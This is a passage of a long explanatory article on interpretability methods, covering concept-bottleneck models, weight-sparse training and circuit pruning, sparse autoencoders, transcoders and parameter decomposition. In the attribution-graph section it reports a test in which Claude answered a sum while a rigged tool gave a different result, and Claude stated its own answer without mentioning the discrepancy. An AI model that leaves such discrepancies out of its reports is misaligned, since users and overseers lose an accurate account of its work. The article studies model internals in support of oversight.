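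Mid-training repaired the model's general abilities more fully than its concepts. Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, had fallen by about a quarter from its peak during the first run. Mid-training raised it from 29.8 to 46.4 per cent. The independence loss fell from 1.91 to 1.55, still far above its level for most of the first run, and concept contribution rose slightly, from 0.851 to 0.876. Steering improved clearly, but its combined score was still just below the score achieved by putting a description in the earlier checkpoint's prompt.

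Suppressing a concept also had side effects. When Guide Labs subtracted the direction for academic and commercial publishing, words such as "ISBN" became less likely, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The publishing direction had been lowering the logits of those unrelated words, so subtracting it raised them. The company now subtracts a concept's contribution only from words the concept makes more likely. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports using suppression to stop the model from producing instructions for explosive devices, but this one example is little evidence of how often the method works.

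Guide Labs also expects built-in concepts to be easier to combine. Its *Steering Interpretable Language Models* points out that patching two directions into an ordinary model together may not produce the sum of their separate effects. In Steerling-8B's final sum, the effects of removing two concepts add up exactly. But Guide Labs steers by changing earlier layers, and the layers that follow are not linear, so the effects of steering two concepts are not guaranteed to add up.

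### Do the named concepts cause anything?

After the February release, a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objected that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts "actually having causal effect on the model's decisions". The post connected this to a wider danger of applying training pressure to the signals people intend to read.

The objection seems wrong about the last step of the computation. The named activations are terms in the sum that produces each logit, so changing one while holding the rest fixed changes the output by a known amount. A probe attached to an ordinary model has no such effect. But the named activations are causes only in a weak sense, because a meaningless direction in the same sum would have an equally exact effect. The results without the residual are stronger evidence because they suggest that most of what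 the model needs for its predictions passes through the concepts, though they don't show how much of it passes through the named ones.

The objection is stronger if "decisions" includes the work of the 32 layers before the split. In the Dallas example, Anthropic's researchers could confirm the Texas step because they intervened in the middle of Claude's computation. In Steerling-8B, the named concepts appear only after the last layer, when the answer is nearly complete. Concepts for Texas and for capital cities might well be active there whether the model had reasoned by way of Texas or memorised the answer, because the word "Austin" relates to both. Many entries on the Atlas list are topics, and a word's topic often describes the answer more than it explains why the model chose it.

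Guide Labs accepts this limit. The concept module holds about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's weights, and the company expects this share to fall below 1 per cent in the largest models if the list of concepts stays the same length. That would lower the module's relative overhead, but it would also leave a growing proportion of the model outside the part that people can read.

A fixed list of concepts makes models easier to compare. An explanation found after training may apply to one network but not to another that performs equally well. Two models trained with Atlas would at least have the same named variables, even if leakage caused those variables to carry different information.

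The fixed list is also the design's main restriction for someone who wants to learn from a model. A language model wrote the original tags from existing text, so the list contains only ideas that people could already name. The ministry's wheat predictor could have a variable for warm nights after flowering if agronomists already suspected that they mattered. Otherwise, anything the model learned about them would be in the unlabelled concepts, the residual or the layers below.

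## Training with most connections removed

Weight-sparse training limits how many connections a network may have without specifying what they carry. The builder therefore doesn't need to list the model's concepts in advance, which isn't possible for someone hoping to learn something new from the model. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream, so training can spread one concept over thousands of weights. There is much less room for this when a neuron has only a few dozen connections, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI expected the remaining connections to be easier to follow.

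The models resemble GPT-2, mostly with 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, called channels. Training runs as usual, except that after each update the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it can keep two of the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1, it keeps 0.9 and −0.7. A zeroed weight can return if a later update moves it further from zero than one of the weights the program kept. The program keeps every weight at the start, then steadily lowers the share it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains.

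The team also set three-quarters of the activations to zero at each point where a part of the model reads or writes. They left one component dense, a table of how strongly each token predicts the next. Anyone can read such a table, and because it stores this information, the few remaining connections don't have to.

### Twenty tasks and a search for small circuits

The training text was Python code generated by OpenAI's models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to tell a "for" loop from a "while" loop.

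For each task, a search looks for the smallest circuit that still works. It can switch off any neuron, any attention channel, and any point where a part reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each of these is a node, and each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge, so a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes 3 nodes and 2 edges. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training text (mean ablation). The search tries to minimise

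task loss + constant × number of nodes left on

and the researchers take the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability, so 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86 per cent.

Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted the training text equally well. The model performed much worse on a circuit's task when only that circuit was deleted.

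Models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and improved prediction, presumably because the same number of connections could go in more places. Longer training improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

### How one model closes a string

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In this model's vocabulary, an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it form a single token, so `print("hello` and `print('hello` differ in one token. The model has to carry that difference to the end of the string.

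Two neurons in the first MLP read the token. The "quote detector" is positive for both single and double quotation marks, while the "quote type classifier" is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Their outputs go into residual channels 985 and 460.

An attention head in layer 10 then does the carrying. A head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position it can look back to. It copies a weighted average of the values, with

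weight on position i = e^(query × key at i) ÷ the sum of e^(query × key at j) over all positions j

In this head, the quote detector supplies the key and the quote type supplies the value. Suppose query × key is 6 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at 19 other tokens. The opening mark then gets a weight of e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + 19), or about 95 per cent, so the head copies the quote type to the final position almost unchanged. A positive value there makes the double mark more likely, and a negative value makes the single mark more likely.

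In this account, the query is constant because the model always looks for the last quotation mark. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at one value across all the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query's effect altogether, so a constant reproduces roughly four-fifths of what the query contributes. The result supports the account well, though the query evidently does a little more outside this task. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to unrelated things elsewhere in the training text.

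The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign that someone could have found the circuit by following connections, without first choosing a task. That possibility matters more than the circuit's size to a reader who wants to discover what a model knows, because nobody can write a test for knowledge they don't suspect it has.

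### Counting brackets by averaging

The circuit that decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two is less tidy. Each opening bracket sends a signal to a head in layer 2. This head's query is almost zero, so every query × key product is about the same and every position gets equal weight. The head therefore outputs a plain average, which the model stores in channel 1249 as a measure of how deeply the list is nested:

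depth signal = opening brackets ÷ tokens so far

A head in layer 4 turns this into a decision. It includes a "sink", a fixed score that competes with the real positions for attention, so the head outputs almost nothing unless the depth signal is strong enough to beat the sink. With an invented threshold of 0.15, the circuit would behave like this:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Depth signal | Brackets predicted | Brackets needed |
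|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 2 | 1 |

The last two rows show how averaging leads to the errors described earlier on long lists and after stray brackets. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists. No programmer would choose to count brackets by averaging, and someone who studied only the model's successes would probably have missed that it does this.

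Gao and colleagues did some tidying by hand to get a simplified drawing of this circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges. For example, they removed a step in which layer 3 amplifies the depth signal, and scaled up the output of layer 2 to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if used freely. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without the task as a guide. They say the same, less firmly, of a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set and whose channels have 100 connections.

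Channel 1249 also carries information in its size, which differs outside a list, inside one list and inside two, so an explanation that only covered when the channel is active would be incomplete. To see how common this is, the team forced each node in the circuits to take just two values and measured how much performance fell. It generally fell less in models with more nonzero weights, whereas models with fewer have smaller circuits, so these two reasonable measures of readability favour different levels of sparsity.

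### Pruned circuits that differ from the model

Jacob Drori repeated the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program and published the results in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). The models had two layers and learned from simple stories instead of code. On two tasks that involve matching pronouns to names, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a task about ending sentences with a question mark or a full stop, only two of the three had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. These results mostly matched the original finding, and the circuits looked sensible.

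Drori then gave the search a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "when" after "when rita went to the woods," and "is" after the same phrase with a male name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that answered with over 95 per cent accuracy. The real task, which calls for "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. The difference is slightly reassuring, but no model learns the nonsense rule from stories, so the search must have assembled the 30-node circuit from parts that do other things.

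Circuits for the real tasks could also work differently from the model. In one pronoun circuit, the only attention head attends equally to every token, because the search had deleted its queries and keys. The circuit still works because the head's remaining values are large on names and tiny elsewhere. In the full model, the same head attends specifically to the name. Another node separates questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but in the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence was a question.

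The most damaging result concerns new inputs. The prompts used for pruning all had the form "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", with one male and one female name. Two rules fit these prompts equally well, and a prompt with two male names separates them:

| Names in the prompt | Rule 1: match the first name | Rule 2: take the opposite of the second name | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
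| Leo, Alex | him | her | him |

The full model was right 89 per cent of the time when the names had opposite genders and 81 per cent when they had the same gender, so it must have been relying mainly on something like rule 1. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, so they had implemented rule 2, which the full model did not follow.

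One cause may be normalisation, which rescales the residual stream's vector to a standard size before the model uses it. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, to a vector of length 10. After rescaling to length 1, the answer's share is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. If pruning leaves two of those nodes and shrinks the vector to length 1, the share is still 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2, so the two nodes appear to have the same effect as all 20. When Drori held the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They handled names of the same gender better in one model but worse in another, so this is not a complete remedy.

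Gao and colleagues also normalise in their models, and after pruning they also fit a scale and offset to the circuit's logits, a step they admit may not be principled. But the replication's numbers don't directly apply to their circuits. Drori replaced deleted activations with zero because this gave smaller circuits than using the average. He later thought the average might have been more faithful, though that meant about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun. A commenter on the post had generally found that the average gave smaller circuits.

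Another commenter compared the search to looking through oddly shaped pieces of metal until one works as a screw, and argued that finding one this way doesn't prove that a screw's shape reveals nothing about its purpose. This is true, but if the search would have found a screw in any heap of scrap, finding one is no evidence that somebody put it there.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results have little bearing on sparse training itself. This seems right, and the flaw weakens some of OpenAI's claims more than others. The bracket circuit is still fairly well supported, because the researchers used it to predict mistakes that the unpruned model then made. The figure of one-sixteenth is less certain, because it is an average over 20 tasks and the team examined circuits by hand for only three of them. For the rest, the figure depends on the pruning method. A stricter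 method, such as one that tests circuits against adversarially chosen ablations, would probably find larger circuits in both sparse and dense models, but nobody knows how this would affect the ratio of their sizes.

### Reading single weights across all text

If sparse training makes a network more readable, some sign of this should appear without pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for such a sign by examining which tokens each weight matters on, across text like the model's whole training set.

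Their program sets a weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function that is true or false at every token. To test a rule, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the rule is true:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight active only where the rule is true − normal loss) ÷ (loss with the weight removed everywhere − normal loss)

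A recovery of 1 means the rule covers every place where the weight helps. The program also computes recovery with the weight active only where the rule is false, and that value should be near 0. A rule that is always true would get perfect scores on both measures without describing anything, so the program rejects any rule that is true for more than half of all tokens. A weight passes if its best remaining rule scores at least 0.75 on the first measure and at most 0.25 on the second.

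One weight in OpenAI's sparse model is described by the rule "the token is 'import' or 'from'". Removing the weight raises the average loss by only 0.00042. Restoring it only at those two words reverses 100 per cent of that increase, while restoring it everywhere else reverses none, so the rule accurately describes where the weight has its effect.

Most weights are not like this. The researchers sampled nonzero MLP weights from OpenAI's model, from one sparse and one dense model by Drori, and from Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Under the strictest test, a weight counts only if its rule holds reliably across ten new samples of text.

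| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), gives ranges of 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which match the single new sample. Repeating the test lowers all the rates but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. The choice of text accounted for about half the variation between weights in Pythia, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in the sparse models.

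This is better evidence for sparse training than the circuit sizes are, because it involves no search for a convenient subset of the network. The models also ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the rules. However, the rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points, so the 15 per cent figure partly reflects how good the rule-writer was. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also note that zeros are trivially interpretable, so the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. This is correct but not very informative, since a model made entirely of zeros would get a perfect score.

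Weights with a large effect on the loss passed more often, about a quarter of the time in the sparse models. The rules that passed are mostly simple. Typical ones check for a particular token or look at its immediate neighbour, and none tracks a state such as being inside an open string. The Python functions could use only nearby tokens, so a weight that matters whenever the text concerns a person would fail even if its role were clear.

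Single weights can reveal detail that activations don't show. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and the rules for its nine incoming weights separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Someone who looked only at the neuron's activations would have labelled it "digits". But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what the model computes with it, and nobody has yet combined such rules into an account of a whole model.

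### Why zeros are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run, even though a model that uses one weight in a thousand should in principle need only a thousandth of the multiplications.

Training this way is inefficient mainly because of the hardware. A graphics processor gets most of its speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. The surviving weights are scattered irregularly through each matrix, so the fast circuits have to process the zeros as well. The slower circuits can skip the zeros, but the team found this worthwhile only when fewer than 1 per cent of the weights were nonzero. Nvidia's chips also have a mode for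 matrices with two zeros in every group of four, which at best doubles the speed.

Training adds further inefficiencies. Any weight set to zero might need to be restored later, so the program computes an update for every weight, and the optimiser stores running averages for all of them. Many neurons also stop responding to any input, which wastes part of the model. Gao and colleagues think better software could recover some of the lost efficiency. They do not expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency, because even a purpose-built chip would need extra space to route each scattered weight separately.

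They therefore doubt that anyone will train a leading model this way. In their announcement, Gao and colleagues set a more modest goal of building a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to help develop a general theory of how such systems work. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked in reply how the method would scale to things like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

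The method worked up to tens of millions of nonzero weights, beyond which the team struggled to keep the circuits readable. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this limit and the amount of computing required as unsolved problems. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained sparse models with about 416 million weights in total. Their sparsest version set 90 per cent of these to zero, leaving roughly 42 million, and the models only had to predict the next step in short, artificial logic proofs. This does little to extend OpenAI's limit, because the number of nonzero weights is similar and the task is far narrower.

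### Bridges to ordinary models

If large sparse models take too much compute to train, a small one might still help people read an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one that was already trained, with "bridges" between them. A bridge sits before each attention block and each MLP. Its encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder translates them back. A bridge works much like a sparse autoencoder, except that its hidden layer is the sparse model's activations.

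Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training uses three penalties:

- the translated activations should match the other model's real ones;
- if the dense model starts a computation and the sparse model finishes it, the output should match the dense model's;
- the same should hold if the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

A four-layer transformer has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign each block to one model or the other. Training on all of them would take a lot of compute, so the team used only runs that switch models once.

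In the first of two trials, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it takes for a single mark, translated the change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. The second trial used code ending in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. The researchers altered a channel that signals lines beginning with words such as "while" and "if", and the dense model became more likely to produce a colon, though the effect was weaker than in the first trial.

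Part of this success follows from the training. The third penalty trains the bridge to produce activations that lead the dense model to the right answer, so a complete translated state for a single-quoted string should produce a single quotation mark. The more impressive result is that changing one channel was enough. Still, the dense model may compute the quote type quite differently, and two hand-picked channels are a small sample. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as cases where a model refuses or deceives, which would take far fewer resources than covering everything.

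Whether a sparse model and a dense one appear to share circuits can depend on how the circuits are compared. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits for the same proof tasks from a dense model and from one in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. The circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. They overlapped a lot when compared by their ten top-scoring attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule.

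### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

It may be possible to get few connections without sparse training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a finished dense model and approximate one of its weight matrices W as a product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can switch this unit off as they would a neuron. The method fits A and B by minimising the error on activations the model produces, so the few connections aren't used to fit inputs that never occur.

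On GPT-2 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models, these units gave circuits with fewer connections than rival methods at the same levels of sufficiency and necessity, and fitting them took less than 1 per cent as much data. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, after some further training of the nonzero values. In the largest model, with 27 billion weights, they replaced one matrix. The method avoids the computation needed for sparse training, but the units still read from and write to the dense model's own activations. Having few connections helps less if each one leads to a number that mixes several features.

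*Sparse Transformer* restricts activations instead of weights. Each MLP in its five-layer model of children's stories has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on their output for a given token. To test how interpretable the neurons were, a language model described each of 100 neurons from examples, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Chance would be 50 per cent.

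The dense model needed only an eighth as many MLP neurons to predict that well. When the researchers trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons. Across the 35 models they trained, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required a network about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. That increase is small compared with a hundredfold increase in computation, but it was measured in very small models. Each neuron also remains connected to every channel of the residual stream, so a reader still has thousands of weights to trace.

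## Reading a model that was trained without constraints

The companies that build the strongest language models don't limit connections or route predictions through named concepts, so reading these models means working with whatever arrangement of features training produced. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing.

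### A dictionary for activations

Let x be the vector at one position in one layer. The autoencoder's encoder works out a strength z for every direction in the dictionary, and its decoder adds the directions back together:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

copy of x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + ... + c

E is a matrix of weights, b and c are offsets, and the d's are the directions. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

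loss = |x − copy of x|² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + ...)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy. The second penalises using many features or strong ones, and λ sets the balance between the two.

In the two-dimensional layer from the first section, A (French text), B (a dog) and C (a quotation) lie at 120 degrees to one another. Suppose an autoencoder has found these three directions, uses −0.1 as the offset b for each, and has a λ of 0.2. For a text that mentions a dog, x is (−0.5, 0.87). The dot products with the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Subtracting 0.1 and applying ReLU leaves strengths of 0, 0.9 and 0, so the copy is 0.9 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (−0.45, 0.78). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, so the loss is 0.19. A perfect copy would need a strength of 1 and have a loss of 0.20, so training with this loss makes the strengths slightly too low. Some newer designs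 avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

A French text that mentions a dog reveals a more serious problem. Its vector is A + B = (0.5, 0.87), and the dictionary could either combine its two existing entries or devote a new one to the combination. At the best possible strengths, the costs are:

| Features used | Strengths | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
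|---|---|---|---|---|
| "French" and "dog" | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| "French text about a dog" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The network stored two separate features, but the loss is lower when a single dictionary entry merges them. A large enough dictionary might have entries for French text about dogs, French text about cats and so on, but none for French text in general. Researchers call this feature splitting.

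Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, whose vectors have 2,304 entries. Each dictionary had 73,728 directions, and a typical token activated between 80 and 320 of them. Training each autoencoder took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

### Naming tens of thousands of features

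No one can inspect that many directions by hand, so researchers have a language model describe them. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then receives the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The feature's score is the share of predictions that are correct. Features from one common type of autoencoder scored 0.90 on average, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing.

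This is a lenient test, because the other 50 passages are random. If a feature responded only to reports of football defeats, the description "sport" would still separate most of its passages from random ones and score well. Another method, intruder detection, uses no description. A language model is given several passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. This measures whether the activating passages have something in common, but it doesn't produce a description that someone could check against the feature's effect on the output.

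### From features to a computation

An autoencoder describes what a layer contains at one point and not how the model got there. A transcoder is a variant that takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, using a few active features in between. Each feature therefore has a direction e that it reads from the residual stream and a direction d that it writes back. Because layers add their outputs to the same stream, a feature's direct effect on a later one is easy to calculate:

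effect of feature 1 on feature 2 = z₁ × (d₁ · e₂)

If the first feature has a strength of 2 and the dot product is 0.6, the first feature adds 1.2 to the second feature's input. Attention heads carry some effects to other positions in the text, and researchers usually hold the attention weights at their values for the prompt. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) replaced GPT-2's attention computation as well, using separate transcoders for queries, keys and values.

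An attribution graph shows the active features for one prompt as nodes and the strongest of these effects as arrows, ending at the predicted token. Anthropic's researchers found the Texas step in the Dallas question this way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later case. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a code-running tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active as Claude read the question, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's result. Claude had worked out the sum before the tool returned its result, and it used its own answer.

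Such a graph explains one answer. To find everything the model knows about arithmetic, someone would need to read the products d₁ · e₂, which researchers call virtual weights, for all pairs of features. Many of these weights are misleading, because features have to share the residual stream's limited number of dimensions, and two features that never occur together can still have a large virtual weight between them. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They note that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku linked features that were never active together across millions of tokens. These weights drop out of any single attribution graph, because z₁ is zero whenever the second feature matters, but they would look like knowledge in a map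 of the whole model.

Transcoders are also substitutes for the MLPs they imitate. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that because transcoders compute in a different form from the original network, it is hard to use them to work out a precise edit of the weights or to predict what the network will do on unfamiliar text.

### How well random dictionaries do

Most types of autoencoder fail an artificial test where the right answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues made up 3,200 feature directions in 100 dimensions, generated vectors by adding about 20 of them at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder with dictionaries of exactly the right size. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types accounted for 71 per cent of the variance in the vectors. But three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them the most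 common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of strengths for each vector, found 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them, while another type found only 3 of the 3,200.

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, so the team tested whether trained dictionaries do better than nearly random ones. To make the nearly random dictionaries, they started each direction at random and let it move only slightly during training, keeping its cosine similarity with the starting point at 0.8 or higher.

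| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a text's topic or sentiment from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while leaving related facts alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last measure comes from a test in which researchers alter features so that, for instance, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

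These dictionaries are only partly random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that began at right angles to a real feature could end up with a similarity of 0.6 to it. The encoder was also free to learn anything. Fixing the directions completely lowered the variance reproduced to 0.58 and the score for changing facts to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training the directions evidently helps.

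The measure based on a single feature performs worst, because in one comparison completely fixed directions and trained ones both scored 0.70. Almost any topic will correlate with at least one of tens of thousands of random directions. An analyst who searched the dictionary of a wheat predictor for a feature that follows warm nights would probably find one even if the model ignored warm nights. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on autoencoders, and they propose that new designs should be required to clearly beat the random versions.

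The features in a dictionary also depend on chance. Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Paulo and Belrose, which found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Korznikov and colleagues add that there is little mathematical reason to expect a unique sparse dictionary. Many dictionaries can reproduce the activations about equally well, and the random starting point helps determine which one training reaches. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat a dictionary as the list of what a model knows. It matters less to someone looking for a hypothesis, who can train several dictionaries, concentrate on features that recur, and then check by ablation whether the model uses them.

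Some researchers now doubt that people need a dictionary to read a language model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied the MLP neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model from Alibaba. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero on each input raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. It could also write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is much harder to do with a vague description.

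Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. Tigges and colleagues are more cautious, since they found some neurons with several unrelated roles and their results are best for strong activations. If they are right about most neurons, the earlier view that reading neurons one at a time mostly fails in language models was too pessimistic, and much of the failure came from the tools used to describe neurons.

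### Splitting the weights

Dictionaries and descriptions of neurons concern activations, whereas parameter decomposition works on the weights, where the model stores what it has learned. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, each made from two vectors:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + ...

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes what each piece does when the matrix receives an input x:

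contribution of a piece = g × (v · x) × u

The piece measures how much of v is present in x and outputs u scaled by that amount. The value g indicates whether the piece matters for this token. If v were the direction for "France" and u the direction for "Paris", a single piece would hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and someone could find it without running the model on a sentence about France.

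*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied the idea to a whole language model in April 2026, although nobody has yet produced a catalogue of facts in this form. The researchers trained a model with four layers and 67 million weights, then split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which remained in use after training. The model needs 205 of them to process a typical token. Besides using the adversarial ablations described earlier, the researchers penalized pieces that were needed too often, because some had been doing two unrelated jobs, one when v · x was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

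Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. One piece of a query matrix responds to forms of "to be" and one piece of a key matrix responds to the word "it", so together they direct attention from "is" back to "it". Another pair makes tokens attend to the ones just before them. This pair acts in several attention heads at once, and removing its contribution destroyed the attention to recent tokens in all of them. Earlier work had usually attributed this behaviour to a single head. As a proof of concept, the researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

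This method seems less prone to feature splitting than transcoders. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available was varied from half to four times the original. The transcoders trained for comparison used almost all their entries, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. In this method, a merged piece for "French text about a dog" would cause errors, because random ablation could leave it switched on alongside the separate pieces for French and dogs, and the output would then count both features twice.

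The account is still far from complete. With all its pieces switched on, the decomposed model predicted text about as well as the original had after 82 per cent of its training. With only the pieces marked as important for each token, it did about as well as the original had after 12 per cent. Ablating the pieces marked as unimportant should make no difference, but when an adversary searched for a damaging combination to ablate, 20 steps were typically enough to cut the probabilities that the model gave to plausible next tokens by more than half. After 160 steps, its predictions bore almost no relation to the original ones. The researchers do not think complete resistance to such attacks is desirable, but the damage shows that some of the supposedly unimportant pieces matter in combination. When they trained transcoders for the same objective as their own method, their method was also no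 longer more accurate than the transcoders for a given number of active parts.

### Describing activations in words

People still have to name the pieces of a decomposition and the entries of a dictionary. In a newer approach, developers train a language model to describe activations in words directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model that receives another model's activations along with an ordinary question, such as which language a text is in. Developers train it on questions whose answers they already know, such as which words come just before or after the point where they took the activations.

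A natural language autoencoder does without questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic made two further copies of the model they wanted to read. One, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the pair for reducing

loss = |original vector − reconstructed vector|²

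Some early pairs, trained without preparation, drifted into garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. The team therefore first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that style. Reconstructions accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the vectors after training on the summaries, and 60 to 80 per cent after full training.

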